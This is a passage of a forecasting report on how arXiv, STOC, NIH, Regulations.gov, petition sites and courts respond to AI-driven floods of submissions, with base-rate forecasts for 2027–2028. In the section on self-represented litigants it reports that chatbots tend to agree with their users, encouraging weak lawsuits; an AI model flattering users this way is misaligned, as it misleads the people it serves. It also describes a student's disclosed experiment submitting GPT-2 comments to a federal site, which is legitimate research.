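NIH also refuses applications that AI has substantially developed. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires investigators to certify that theirs comply. Rees and Wilsdon call such bans impossible to enforce. DHS's experience with H-1B employers supports their view, since repeat registrations more than doubled in the year after it introduced a certification. Quality thresholds also leave reviewers a larger share of applications to rank than they used to. In the funders' analysis, only 5% of applications fell short of the threshold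 in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018.

### arXiv's successive restrictions

Volunteer moderators check arXiv's papers for basic quality and relevance. In September 2026 the 40,363 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. arXiv has introduced four restrictions in about a year:

- In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless the author could prove that a journal or conference had accepted them (The Decoder).
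- On 21 January 2026 it began requiring first-time authors to find an established arXiv author in their field to endorse them (Library Learning Space (2026)). An email address from a university had been enough before.
- In May it announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear proof that nobody checked the AI's output, such as references to papers that don't exist.
- On 1 October it limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month.

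arXiv had already limited authors to three papers in process at once since 2024, as theHigherGeometer (2026) notes. Individual moderators could also slow down prolific authors at their discretion. The 2025 rule was therefore not its first limit, which adds to the doubt about when its surge began.

The ban can affect only a small share of papers. The Next Web cites a study that found a fabricated reference in one paper in 277 in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. If the same rate held on arXiv, the ban would affect about 150 of the 42,000 papers in a month. Authors could also avoid it by checking their references, possibly with AI tools.

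Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a small proportion of authors send many low-quality papers. The monthly limit targets these authors, whose submissions can delay other people's papers by days or weeks. The limit covers all subjects and includes rejected papers. But each paper counts only against the person who uploads it, so telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns. Ten co-authors can upload 20 papers a month between them, compared with two for someone who works alone.

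Few researchers working alone produce 24 good papers a year, so the limit is more likely to hurt someone who finishes three papers before the same conference deadline, or who uses half a month's allowance on a paper that moderators reject. The endorsement rule probably excludes more genuine authors, especially first-time authors at universities where nobody else posts to arXiv. The one-year ban can fall on co-authors who were not careless, because arXiv generally holds all consenting co-authors responsible for a paper (CERN Courier).

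arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the limit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 1,789 more than in September, but part of the rise came from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. STOC required authors to put their papers on arXiv before submitting them, and its deadline was 2 November. It received 1,665 papers, though many would have gone to arXiv anyway and some were posted before October. A fair test of the limit needs several more months of data.

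### STOC's limit of five papers per author

The two conferences before STOC 2027, a theoretical computer science conference, each drew about 800 submissions. According to STOC's explanation of its 2027 rules, the organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600, and perhaps many more without new policies. They had seen submissions rise in a year by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other conferences in the field. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, had gone from 20,000 to 60,000.

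Each author could appear on at most five submissions. The organisers also made submissions public, with authors' names, and required a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn.

STOC's public list has 1,665 papers, slightly above the top of the expected range and more than double the usual number. The committee has 99 members, so each has about 17 papers instead of eight. The number grew faster than at SODA and ITCS, which closed earlier in the year. The restrictions may have reduced the number, but they did not keep it near the old level. A limit per author doesn't restrict the number of new authors, and most researchers value a STOC publication far more than the few hours a video takes.

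Since the limit counts every author, a group can't avoid it by taking turns submitting, as it can on arXiv. The limit could exclude students whose supervisor already has five papers, because they would have to drop either the supervisor's name or the submission. The video may exclude more people. STOC's instructions allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits, which puts nervous speakers and people with weak spoken English at a disadvantage. However, production quality doesn't count under the instructions, and STOC's call for papers lets authors ask the chair for an exception to any rule.

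The two limits also interact. An author who uploaded every paper personally could have posted two to arXiv in October and two more on the first two days of November. To post a fifth, the author would have had to use a co-author's account or upload a paper earlier.

### Will a large job platform cap or charge all applicants?

As worded, this question is already settled. Freelancer.com caps bids and charges for more, and LinkedIn's one-click Easy Apply button has a daily limit that job seekers commonly report as about 50. A more useful question is whether, on 31 December 2027, LinkedIn or Indeed will limit every US job seeker without a paid plan to 100 or fewer applications a month, or charge them to apply. The platforms' help pages, or dated copies of them, would settle it.

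A platform can change its terms overnight, like the institutions in the quick group. But employers read the applications, so the platform bears little of the burden, much as phone carriers do with robocalls. As far as public reporting shows, about 18 months have passed since LinkedIn's report without a cap this strict. A quick institution would go that long without one 16% of the time, and a slow institution 84% of the time. If the two groups were equally likely at first, the chance that a platform belongs to the quick group is now 16%.

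The estimates for the next 13 months are 74% for the quick group and about 21% for a slow institution whose surge is 18 months old. That gives:

0.16 × 0.74 + 0.84 × 0.21 = 29%

The chance that one platform adds any new restriction is 29%. Of the eight first restrictions in the earlier episodes, two were caps that applied to everyone, if arXiv's 2024 limit counts as its first. Adding one imagined case of each outcome gives 3 in 10, so the chance that one platform adds a cap for everyone is 29% × 30%, or about 9%. If two platforms acted independently, the chance that at least one would add such a cap would be 17%. LinkedIn and Indeed face much the same pressures, so 12% is more reasonable.

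The odds should then fall by half, because platforms make money from activity and could sell applicants a higher limit or sell employers sorting software. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, employers were no worse off overall because lower wages made up for weaker hires, though employers do lose time reading applications. The forecast is 6%. A trial of a monthly cap in any country would be a reason to raise it to at least 25%.

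### Will NIH lower its limit?

This forecast resolves yes if an NIH notice in force on 31 December 2027 limits principal investigators to fewer than six applications a year. NIH counts applications by the round in which its advisory councils consider them, so a lower limit for 2028 could already apply to applications sent in autumn 2027, and that would count as yes.

The reference class is the eight institutions that had adopted a first restriction. Four of them were known to have added another within two years, and arXiv's record makes it five. With one imagined case of each outcome, the starting estimate rises from 50% to 6 in 10. The NIH limit follows a named investigator, who can't easily get a second identity, so the odds fall by half and the estimate becomes 43%. At a constant hazard, the chance over 13 months is:

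1 − 0.57^(13/24) = 26%

Most institutions added a different kind of measure the second time. Only the White House clearly tightened the same numerical rule, by raising its petition threshold again. Adding the imagined cases changes the rate from 1 in 5 to 2 in 7, or 29%. Multiplying 0.26 by 0.29 gives a forecast of 8%.

NIH could reduce the limit with a notice, without new legislation, which is why the forecast isn't even lower. But a limit of three or four would affect many more scientists than the 1.3% affected now, including people who are resubmitting work at reviewers' request. If NIH reported that total applications had kept rising under the limit, the forecast would roughly double, to about 15%.

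### Will arXiv's monthly limit survive?

This question resolves yes if arXiv's published policy on 31 December 2027 limits an ordinary submitter to two or fewer new papers per calendar month.

The best comparison is with standing rules that their makers could have dropped, leaving out closures, which are usually short by design. Six earlier cases have had at least 15 months to run, the age arXiv's limit will have reached by then. Five stayed in place or became stricter:

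- the White House petition threshold
- Washington State's right to refuse bot requests
- Google's rules for bulk senders
- the H-1B rule of one chance per person
- arXiv's own limit of three papers in process

The measure lasted in five of the six cases, the exception being the US patent office's cap on claims. Adding two imagined cases, one in which the measure lasts and one in which it does not, makes the rate 6 in 8, or 75%.

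Boboris called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what authors using AI should be allowed to submit, which is a reason to halve the odds. But submissions are growing by about 40% a year, which would bring arXiv about 62,000 papers in December 2027, and institutions seldom loosen a limit while their workload is rising that fast. That is a reason to double the odds, so the two adjustments cancel and the forecast stays at 75%. New moderation software that clears the backlog would lower the forecast. So would counting papers against every author instead of only the uploader, because arXiv would then probably have to allow more than two a month.

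## Forecasts for public comments

arXiv can limit each submitter to two papers a month because it has no duty to consider what people send. A US federal agency has that duty when people comment on a proposed rule, so it can't simply cap them. The forecasts here are about the checks and channels on Regulations.gov, the website that takes comments for most federal agencies.

### What agencies must do with comments

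Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, an agency that wants to issue a rule must usually publish a draft and invite written comments. It must consider the comments and respond to the significant ones, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency ignores a serious objection. Ten thousand letters that say only "I oppose this" don't create a duty to respond, but one letter showing that the rule would close small rural hospitals may force the agency to rewrite it or explain why it didn't.

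Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to read and answer comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the APA does not require agencies to consider how many comments arrive. For a July 2026 review of how tax regulations are made, Internal Revenue Service (IRS) officials told GAO, Congress's auditor, that their legal duties don't change with the number of comments and that they must consider every unique comment, whether or not AI wrote it.

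The workload depends heavily on how many comments are unique. Software can group 30,000 copies of one letter so that officials read it only once. But if a chatbot rewrites the letter for each sender, officials have 30,000 different texts to read, which takes 1,000 hours at two minutes each. The IRS officials raised this problem.

The number of comments still matters politically, because reporters treat it as a measure of public opinion and politicians read the reports. Campaigns therefore have a reason to send as many comments as they can, even though an agency may not treat them as votes.

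### Fake comments before and after language models

In 2017 the FCC, the US telecoms regulator, received about 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. In 2021 the New York attorney general reported that about 18 million of the comments were fake. The broadband industry had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments, or about 49 cents each. Many of these carried the names of real people who had not agreed. One college student who opposed the repeal submitted 7.7 million comments under invented names.

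People faked comments in the FCC's 2017 net neutrality proceeding without language models, but their cruder methods left traces. The data scientist Jeff Kao found more than a million comments made by swapping synonyms into the same sentences, a pattern that text-comparison software can detect. The FCC repealed the rules that December. Each side had nearly the same number of fake comments, so the episode is weak evidence on whether fake volume can sway an agency.

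Two years later Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, tested whether machine-written comments could pass unnoticed. He trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on past comments. His program then submitted 1,001 generated comments to a federal website collecting views on changes to Idaho's Medicaid programme, 55% of the 1,810 the site received. He asked people to tell a sample of these from human comments, and they did no better than chance. Weiss then told officials and withdrew the comments. Current models write far better than GPT-2, so officials today can't expect to pick out generated comments by reading them.

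### Four changes to Regulations.gov

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran Regulations.gov until 2019, when the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the government's property and technology, took over.

| Date | Change | Effect on someone writing one comment |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Temporary limits on access by outside software | None |
| February 2021 | Captcha on the website, and a bulk channel for verified organizations | One box to tick |
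| 8 August 2025 | Bulk channel closed to everyone except federal agencies | Can no longer comment through a campaign's own page |
| 4 September 2026 | One submission can no longer count as many | None |

The 2018 limits on the Regulations.gov API came after reports of fraudulent comments. According to Sunlight Foundation's *In the wake of fraudulent comments, Regulations.gov revises API policy* (2018), a programmer lost access on 20 January, and the EPA confirmed the restrictions only on 8 March, a week after the foundation asked about them.

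GSA explained the 2021 changes in *Celebrating the 75th anniversary of the Administrative Procedure Act* (2021). The captcha was meant to admit only "real people", but individuals could still comment anonymously. The bulk channel, the POST API, let an organization's software submit its members' comments directly. In *New Regulations.gov API*, the GW Regulatory Studies Center had predicted that this channel could reduce days of work to a few lines of code.

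To use the channel, an organization had to give GSA its name, address, phone number and tax ID so that GSA could check that the organization existed. It also had to certify that, to the best of its knowledge, the comments came from real people. GSA limited each organization's access key to 500 requests an hour. At one request per comment, that allowed 720,000 comments in a 60-day period, far more than almost any campaign would need.

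The 2026 change fixed a flaw in the public comment count. Anyone who attached a file to a comment could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on one docket, the online folder for a proposed rule, where the count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. They published the flaw in July. They worked out from archived copies of the site's code that GSA removed the question about how many people a comment represented within a three-hour window on 4 September, and relabelled the count six days later. They don't know whether their post prompted the change.

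GSA has not corrected the older counts. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on an Office of Management and Budget (OMB) plan to change federal grant rules, but the site has posted 164,654. For a maintenance order covering a single Airbus model, the site lists 656,575 comments received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad can't prove that anyone inflated the received count, but they can't think of another explanation.

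The number of posted comments is a safer basis for a forecasting question, but it can be far below the number received. The EPA often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. Its proposal on which waters federal law protects lists 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted, and mass campaigns probably explain much of that gap.

The question on the form also had a legitimate use. A group could combine its members' letters into one file and state how many it contained. After the bulk channel closed, this was one of the easier ways left to submit many comments at once. Such a file now presumably counts as one submission.

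### Why GSA closed the bulk channel

GSA closed the channel on a Friday and told the affected organizations the following Monday. In its email, which a forum reposted as *Regulations.gov API* (2025), it apologized for not giving notice and said people could still comment through the website. It gave no reason and did not mention AI. Techdirt's *The Government Makes It Harder For The Public To Comment On Regulatory Proceedings* reports that GSA was not explaining the decision to those who asked.

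Critics think the closure was meant to reduce opposition to the Trump administration's deregulation. In *No Comment*, written for the consumer group Public Citizen, Skerry argues that the closure favours corporations, whose lobbyists already know the website well. Most members of the public comment only when a group they trust sends them a draft and a simple way to submit it. More than 120 groups asked GSA to restore the channel.

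The Center for Reproductive Rights was urging supporters to comment on a Department of Veterans Affairs rule on reproductive health services when the channel closed partway through the comment period. The center's *Request Under the Freedom of Information Act* (2025) asked for GSA's internal messages, including any about letting businesses and trade groups keep their access. The request later went to administrative appeal, according to the center's *GSA FOIA* page.

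The critics are right that the closure made commenting harder for people who relied on these groups, but no public evidence establishes GSA's motive. AI is a poor explanation, because GSA closed the only electronic route that checked which organization was sending comments and left open the web form, which has only a captcha. Concern about inflated totals is also a poor explanation. The bulk channel let senders declare how many submissions a file contained, but GSA kept the same question on the public form for another 13 months. Forecasters should therefore not count the closure as a response to AI or to a surge unless GSA's records show otherwise.

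The closure didn't end large campaigns either. The OMB docket, which closed in July 2026, and a Census Bureau proposal about whom the census should count each received more than 100,000 comments. Campaigns now have to persuade supporters to use the website. They probably lose some supporters this way, but nobody has measured how many.

### Whether AI has caused a surge

The clearest official complaint about AI-written comments concerns two tax proposals from 2023. One, on reporting sales of digital assets such as cryptocurrency, has 44,821 comments. IRS officials told GAO that people had used AI to write comments on it, which raised the number of comments and the workload. GAO confirmed that some commenters said they had used AI. It also found people complaining that AI-written submissions would drown out their own.

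The other proposal, on a tax credit for clean hydrogen, came out four months later and has 29,989 comments, two-thirds as many as the proposal that drew the AI complaints. Templates that interest groups had given their members produced these comments, which probably took much less reading.

Officials said the comments did not substantially delay either rule and that they had enough staff at the time. The IRS has software that groups near-identical comments but has used it on only about five proposed regulations. It has no way to identify AI-written comments. GAO recommended a policy for mass and AI-assisted comments, but the Treasury refused, saying its guidelines were deliberately non-prescriptive. A department under strain would probably have been more interested in such a policy. These dockets date from the first 13 months after ChatGPT's release, so they can't show whether there was a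 surge in 2026.

For *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, the Technology Policy Institute ran an AI-text detector on all 144 comments in two FCC proceedings, one on moving phone networks to internet technology and the other on satellite licensing. The detector classed 131 (91%) as fully human-written and two as fully AI-generated. The other 11 contained smaller amounts of text that looked machine-written. In one of those, from the satellite company Embratel, the opening sections looked human-written but the routine technical sections did not, possibly because lawyers had used AI to draft them.

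The institute acknowledges that detectors make mistakes and that most commenters in these proceedings were companies and trade groups. Those commenters already had lawyers, so AI saved them little. We can learn almost nothing from this result about a dispute that attracts 100,000 members of the public.

The long-run figures show rapid growth that began well before chatbots. Marcum and Paine counted 19.77 million published comments on 62,432 dockets.

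| Period | Published comments per year | Growth per year since the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2007 | 46,000 | – |
| 2008–2015 | 279,000 | 25% |
| 2016–2025 | 1.52 million | 21% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the midpoint of one period to the midpoint of the next. It shows no acceleration, although the last period combines seven years before ChatGPT's release with three after it. The early figures are also less reliable, because agencies moved to the site gradually.

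This growth did not come from agencies opening more dockets. Most dockets attract very few comments and a few attract enormous numbers. Marcum and Paine find that these very large dockets are becoming more common, which is some evidence for a surge. But people also comment more when a proposal is more controversial, and the OMB and Census Bureau proposals departed sharply from earlier, dull versions of the same rules.

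Because of this pattern, the growth formula used for journals forecasts comments poorly. Comments posted on the OMB proposal alone equal 11% of the whole site's total in an average year. Whether an agency faces a surge in 2027 therefore depends mainly on whether it proposes something large groups oppose. In a surge, AI would affect how many different letters the agency's staff have to read.

Agencies are also looking for ways to read more comments. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, asked in October 2026 for views on how agencies process them. In 2021 it recommended grouping identical comments and flagging computer-generated ones.

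### Planning objections in England and a consultation in Japan

English councils must consider objections that arrive during the consultation on a planning application. They can give weight only to planning matters, such as traffic or loss of light, and not to a fall in the value of a neighbour's house. Objector, the tool the Georges built in Kent, looks for policy grounds that apply, so it may turn complaints that planners could have set aside into objections they have to address.

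The number of objections to a planning application can have more formal effect in England than in the United States. Council officers decide most applications, but in many places a set number of objections sends an application to a committee of elected councillors. If that number is ten, one neighbour could use a chatbot to draft letters for themselves and nine willing friends, and reach it in an evening.

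Councils generally expect objectors to give a name and address, a mild identity check that Regulations.gov lacks. This makes invented objectors easier to catch but does nothing about real neighbours who send longer and better letters. A change to what triggers a committee decision is more likely than stricter identity checks. The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 lets ministers set national rules on which applications go to a committee, and these rules could override local triggers. The government wanted faster decisions on new building, so a forecaster should not attribute this change to AI if it comes.

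Schmitz and colleagues describe how Japanese authorities used a much blunter method, blocking particular IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. Many people in an office or on a mobile network may share one address, so blocking a heavy sender can also block everyone else who uses it. The sender can get around the block by switching connections, so it works best in a consultation that lasts only a few weeks, when there is little time to adapt.

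A US agency would take a bigger risk by copying this. Someone whose comment never arrived could ask a court to overturn the rule, arguing that the agency had refused to hear a significant objection. Labelling or grouping comments after they arrive is safer.

### Will Regulations.gov verify who is commenting?

This question resolves yes if, on 31 December 2027, Regulations.gov requires members of the public to prove who they are, for example with a government login or an identity document, before they can submit an individual comment. A captcha, an emailed code or an optional login does not count.

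GSA controls the site and needs no new law to change the form. The site's managers made four changes in the 107 months from January 2018 to December 2026, or one about every 27 months. At a constant rate, the chance of at least one more in the next 13 months is:

1 − e^(−13/27) = 38%

None of the four required individuals to prove their identity. Adding one imagined case that did and one that didn't gives 1 in 6, or 17%, and 38% × 17% is about 6%.

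The odds should then fall by half, because GSA chose to keep anonymous comments when it added the captcha, and even the bill now before Congress would not require agencies to learn who a commenter is. Many agencies also accept comments by post or email, so commenters could easily avoid a website login. The forecast is 3%.

Pressure for such a check will probably grow as captchas become less effective against AI agents. If GSA began testing a login on the comment form, the forecast should rise to about 25%. It should not go much higher without a legal opinion that agencies may refuse anonymous comments, since an identity check could also turn away a sizeable share of genuine commenters.

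### Will Congress pass the Comment Integrity and Management Act?

The bill would require agencies to verify, "to the greatest extent possible", that a human submitted each electronic comment, but a person could still submit one that AI had written. Agencies would also have to publish a policy on computer-generated comments and label mass comments. The bill defines mass comments as "identical, or substantively identical", so officials would have to decide whether 30,000 differently worded letters making the same point qualify.

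An earlier version passed the House on 6 May 2024 without a recorded vote. Jamie Raskin, a Democrat, spoke in its favour (Congressional Record, *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024*, 2024). A Senate committee sent it to the full Senate on 17 December, according to FastDemocracy's page on the bill, but it lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

Its Republican sponsor, Clay Higgins, reintroduced it in 2026. His office describes the bill as a response to the growing use of AI and automated tools to flood agencies with comments, and AI was also part of the stated reason in 2024. The House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) announced the committee's approval on 22 July. The vote was 24 to 19, and Legis1 lists every vote in favour as Republican and every vote against as Democratic.

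The text had changed little. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), as introduced, would have let agencies post one sample of a mass comment with a count of the copies. The committee's version, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), dropped that option. Higgins said the changes answered the Democrats' concerns. After the bulk channel closed, Democrats may have come to distrust how the administration would use the bill, but that is a guess.

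This question resolves yes if the bill, or a later one that requires agencies to verify that humans submitted electronic comments, is law on 31 December 2027. The starting estimate for a body that needs a rule or law is 10% over 13 months, or odds of 1 to 9. The party-line vote is a reason to halve the odds, because no version can pass either chamber of the next Congress without Democratic votes. The limited time is a reason to halve them again, because the current bill lapses on 3 January 2027 and the 2024 version took more than nine months to go from introduction to the Senate's calendar, even with support from both parties. That leaves odds of 1 to 36, or about 3%.

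Passing the bill would not quickly change the comment form. If it became law on 1 March 2027, OMB would have until late October to issue guidance. Agencies would have until March 2028 to adopt their policies, up to 60 more days to post them, and until September 2028 to update their websites. The chance that the bill forces a new check on commenters by the end of 2027 is therefore below 1%. A single question about whether Congress will "require human verification" would not distinguish the bill's passage from the start of new checks.

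### Will GSA reopen the bulk channel?

This question resolves yes if, on 31 December 2027, organizations outside the federal government can again apply for and use a channel that submits their supporters' comments to Regulations.gov in bulk. Either an announcement from GSA or a successful submission by such an organization would settle it. GSA's instructions for programmers are not sufficient evidence, because in August 2026 they still described the channel as if it were open, a year after GSA said it was updating them.

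The comparison is the set of standing rules that supplied the arXiv forecast, of which an estimated 75% last at least 15 months. At a constant rate, the chance that one ends within 13 months is:

1 − 0.75^(13/15) = 22%

*Clarkesworld* and curl reopened their forms within weeks, but both had closed them to get through a flood of submissions or a holiday, and GSA has never described its closure as temporary. The odds should be halved because the same president will be in office for the whole period, and halved again because GSA has kept the channel closed for almost 16 months despite the groups' letter. The forecast is 7%.

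Reopening the channel would be easy, because GSA built it and could restore it without a new law. A court order, or released records showing that some outside groups had kept their access, would justify raising the forecast to about 20%. Another large docket would matter much less, since campaigns have already shown that they can fill one through the website.

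## Forecasts for petitions and court filings

A US agency may ignore how many comments a proposed rule attracts, but a petition on a government site needs a certain number of signatures to get a reply or a chance of a debate. The site's operators can raise that number, whereas a court has to decide every case it has the power to hear. The forecasts here close on 31 December 2028, a year later than the earlier ones, because courts change their rules slowly.

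### What the White House thresholds did

The Obama administration opened its petition site, We the People, in September 2011 and promised an official reply to any petition that gathered 5,000 signatures within 30 days. Anyone aged 13 or over with a verified email address could sign, including people outside the United States. In the first days people posted more than 7,800 petitions and opened more than 375,000 accounts, according to Pew Research Center's *The background of the ‘We the People’ website*. The White House raised the threshold to 25,000 on 3 October 2011 and to 100,000 on 15 January 2013. Nextgov's *First White House Petition Crosses Raised Response Threshold* (2013) reports that, at the second increase, officials said they had found it difficult to give full and timely replies.

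Pew Research Center's *‘We the People’* covers the 4,799 petitions in the site's archive up to July 2016.

| Signatures needed | Period | Archived petitions that qualified |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | First 12 days | 44% |
| 25,000 | October 2011 to mid-January 2013 | 9% |
| 100,000 | From mid-January 2013 | 2% |

The share fell almost in inverse proportion to the threshold. Raising the threshold fivefold divided the share by 4.9, and raising it fourfold divided the share by about 4.5. If people had posted the same kinds of petition throughout, the first increase would have left 35 of every 44 previously qualifying petitions (80%) without a reply, and the second would have left 7 of every 9 (78%) without one.

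But the petitions changed too. The site was new and in the news when it opened, and 31 petitions from its first day reached 5,000 signatures. The three busiest months came after Obama's re-election in November 2012, just before the second increase. Some organisers also stop campaigning once they reach the target, and others don't start if it looks out of reach. A better estimate would count the petitions that drew between 25,000 and 99,999 signatures after January 2013, because the second increase shut them out.

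The archive also omits every petition with fewer than 150 signatures. People had posted more than 473,000 petitions by November 2016, so the archive holds about 1% of them, and 2% of the archive is about one in 5,000 of all petitions posted. The exclusion was also mild because a petition below the threshold for a guaranteed reply lost only that guarantee and stayed on the site.

The average wait for a reply to a qualifying petition rose from 133 days for petitions created in 2011 to 271 days for those created in 2013, the year of the strictest threshold, then fell to 34 days for those created in the first half of 2016. The 2013 wait may have been longer because staff were clearing older petitions. The share of replies with a named author fell from 95% in 2012 to 8% by 2015, and writing as an anonymous team may have saved staff as much time as the threshold did.

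The 34-day figure is probably too low, because Pew's data stop in July 2016 and leave out later replies. Nextgov's average of 54 days for petitions that passed 25,000 signatures has the same problem, since it dates from February 2013, when many of the slowest replies hadn't arrived.

### Will the UK Parliament raise its thresholds?

On the UK Parliament's petition site, the government replies to petitions that reach 10,000 signatures, and petitions that reach 100,000 are considered for a debate. British citizens and UK residents can sign, and a petition stays open for six months. This question resolves yes if the site's published rules on 31 December 2028 require more than 10,000 signatures for a reply or more than 100,000 for consideration for a debate.

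Making petitions easier to write matters little. We the People limited a petition's description to 800 characters, which never took long to write, and the hard part was finding supporters. AI agents could make signing easier, though it already takes only a few clicks. Double counting is a bigger risk. OpenAI plans to give its Dots their own email addresses, so a site that accepts one signature per address could count some people twice.

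Both thresholds have stood unchanged since July 2015. The question closes in 25 months, and about five and a half periods of that length have passed since then. Adding one imagined period with an increase and one without gives 1 in 7.5, or 13%. The odds should be halved, to give a forecast of 7%, because MPs only have to consider a debate and can decline it, so a rush of successful petitions creates less work than it did at the White House. If the number of petitions passing 100,000 signatures doubled within a year, the forecast should rise to about 20%, since the White House took less than two weeks to act.

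### People suing without a lawyer

Nan Zhong, an engineering manager at Google, wanted to sue four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son. He contacted about 80 lawyers and legal organisations, but none took the cases, according to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. He and his son drafted the complaints with AI in early 2025 and have since won several procedural rulings.

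In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation, such as suits over recalled products. The table uses fiscal years, which end in September.

| Year | Cases with a self-represented party | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 average | 23,210 | About 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
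| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

The growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers, who brought 19,705 such cases a year from 2015 to 2022 and 39,167 in 2025. Filings by people with lawyers did not fall, which suggests that most of the new plaintiffs would not otherwise have sued. Some may still have chosen to sue without a lawyer instead of hiring one, if other people who hired lawyers made up for them in the count.

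The share of self-represented cases rose most in areas where many people already represented themselves, such as civil rights (51% before AI tools) and foreclosure (31%). It barely moved in patent, product liability and insurance cases. All but six states had more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

Self-represented cases have become busier as well as more numerous. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, the motions, orders and other events on a case's official record, during each case's first 180 days. Entries per self-represented case rose 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, and entries per court rose 158%, which implies that each court had about 87% more of these cases (2.58 ÷ 1.38 = 1.87). The cases still finish about as quickly as they did before the pandemic, so courts have absorbed the extra work so far. Some federal judges still call the trend an "existential threat",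 according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*.

*The New Pro Se*, a separate analysis by Or Cohen-Sasson, covers about 2.8 million filings and gives almost the same result. The share of cases from self-represented plaintiffs rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% after it, and reached 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. The share grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before the release and about 3 points a year afterwards, without a sudden jump. A tool that people adopted gradually would produce that pattern. Both studies use the same federal case records, so their agreement confirms the count but adds little evidence about the cause.

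### What happens to the new cases

According to Shah and Levy's figures in Law360 Pulse, judges dismissed about 60% of self-represented cases before AI tools and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, and people representing themselves still win fewer than 1% of cases. If those shares applied to every case in a year, dismissals would have nearly doubled, from about 13,900 a year to 26,100 in 2025. Settlements would have risen from about 4,600 to 9,500, so about twice as many people would be getting something from the courts. These estimates are rough because recent outcomes come mostly from cases that ended quickly.

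AI-written complaints may do worse than others. In *The New Pro Se*, judges dismissed 61.1% of complaints that showed signs of AI drafting and 53.6% of those that did not. Of the cases with those signs, 47.8% ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39.0% of the others. Among cases with a clear judgment, the win rates were 6.4% and 8.4%, but the first represents three wins in 47 cases, too few for a reliable comparison.

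Cohen-Sasson told Law360 Pulse that AI removes two filters. The work of drafting a complaint used to deter people with weak claims, and a lawyer might have told them their case was poor, whereas chatbots tend to agree with their users. Defenders of burdens rely on the first filter. But some people with good claims now get to court and then lose. James Tyminski, an Ohio lawyer who represents defendants, described a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently with AI. The court struck most of them and dismissed the case, though Tyminski thought a lawyer would have recovered something for the plaintiff.

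### The dispute over the cause

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy's data can't show that AI caused the rise in self-represented filings. It notes that these filings began to grow in 2021, before ChatGPT, while household debt was climbing. They also grew by 42% between 2008 and 2012, around the Great Recession. In 2025 federal agencies dropped many consumer protection and civil rights cases, which may have left people to sue for themselves. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts similarly told Law360 Pulse that nobody has shown AI is causing lawsuits that would not otherwise have been filed.

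Shah and Levy call their paper descriptive and don't claim to have shown this either. They say only that the pattern is hard to explain unless AI played some part. The disagreement is about how well the other explanations fit.

Debt is a poor explanation for the rise in self-represented cases, at least in federal court. People who fall behind on their bills get sued, so hardship should produce more defendants without lawyers, but cases in which only the defendant was self-represented fell from 4,650 a year to 3,896. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who obtained a fee waiver also fell, from 42.3% to 35.9%. Neither study covered state courts, though, where most debt suits are filed. The retreat of federal agencies could explain part of the 2025 jump in the self-represented share, but that share had already reached 14.5% in the year ending September 2024.

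The Georgetown reply also questions the reliability of AI detectors, partly because nobody had benchmarked this one on legal writing. Shah and Levy's test answers much of that objection. They ran the detector on 1,600 complaints, and it flagged one of the 800 filed before ChatGPT's release and 18% of those filed in early 2026.

A bigger problem for the AI explanation is that too few complaints show signs of AI drafting. In the two categories that *The New Pro Se* examined most closely, the share with such signs rose by 9.8 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. An increase of that size across the 41,490 cases in 2025 would be about 4,100 cases, less than a quarter of the 18,280 above the old average. Doubling it would still account for less than half of them.

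AI can help without leaving a trace, though. A chatbot can tell someone they have a claim and explain the procedure, and the person can then fill in a standard court form by hand. AI probably caused a substantial part of the rise, but nobody can yet say how much. This matters for forecasting because a rule about AI-written text would affect only the filings in which AI use is visible.

### German social courts

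Germany's social courts hear disputes over pensions, health insurance and unemployment benefits. Claimants pay no court fee and don't need a lawyer, and the judge has to investigate the facts. Writing the claim was one of the few obstacles left, which may help explain the 55% rise in cases in 2025 that some of these courts attribute mostly to AI.

A judge can charge someone at least €150 for continuing an abusive case after a warning. But the judge has to read the case and give the warning first, so the charge does little to reduce the work of handling a 4,000-page letter. A general fee would need a federal law. Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, proposed one in the mid-2000s, around the time a benefit reform caused an earlier surge in claims at these courts, but it never became law. More judges and longer waits are therefore likelier than a general fee in the next few years.

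### Why courts can't cap filings

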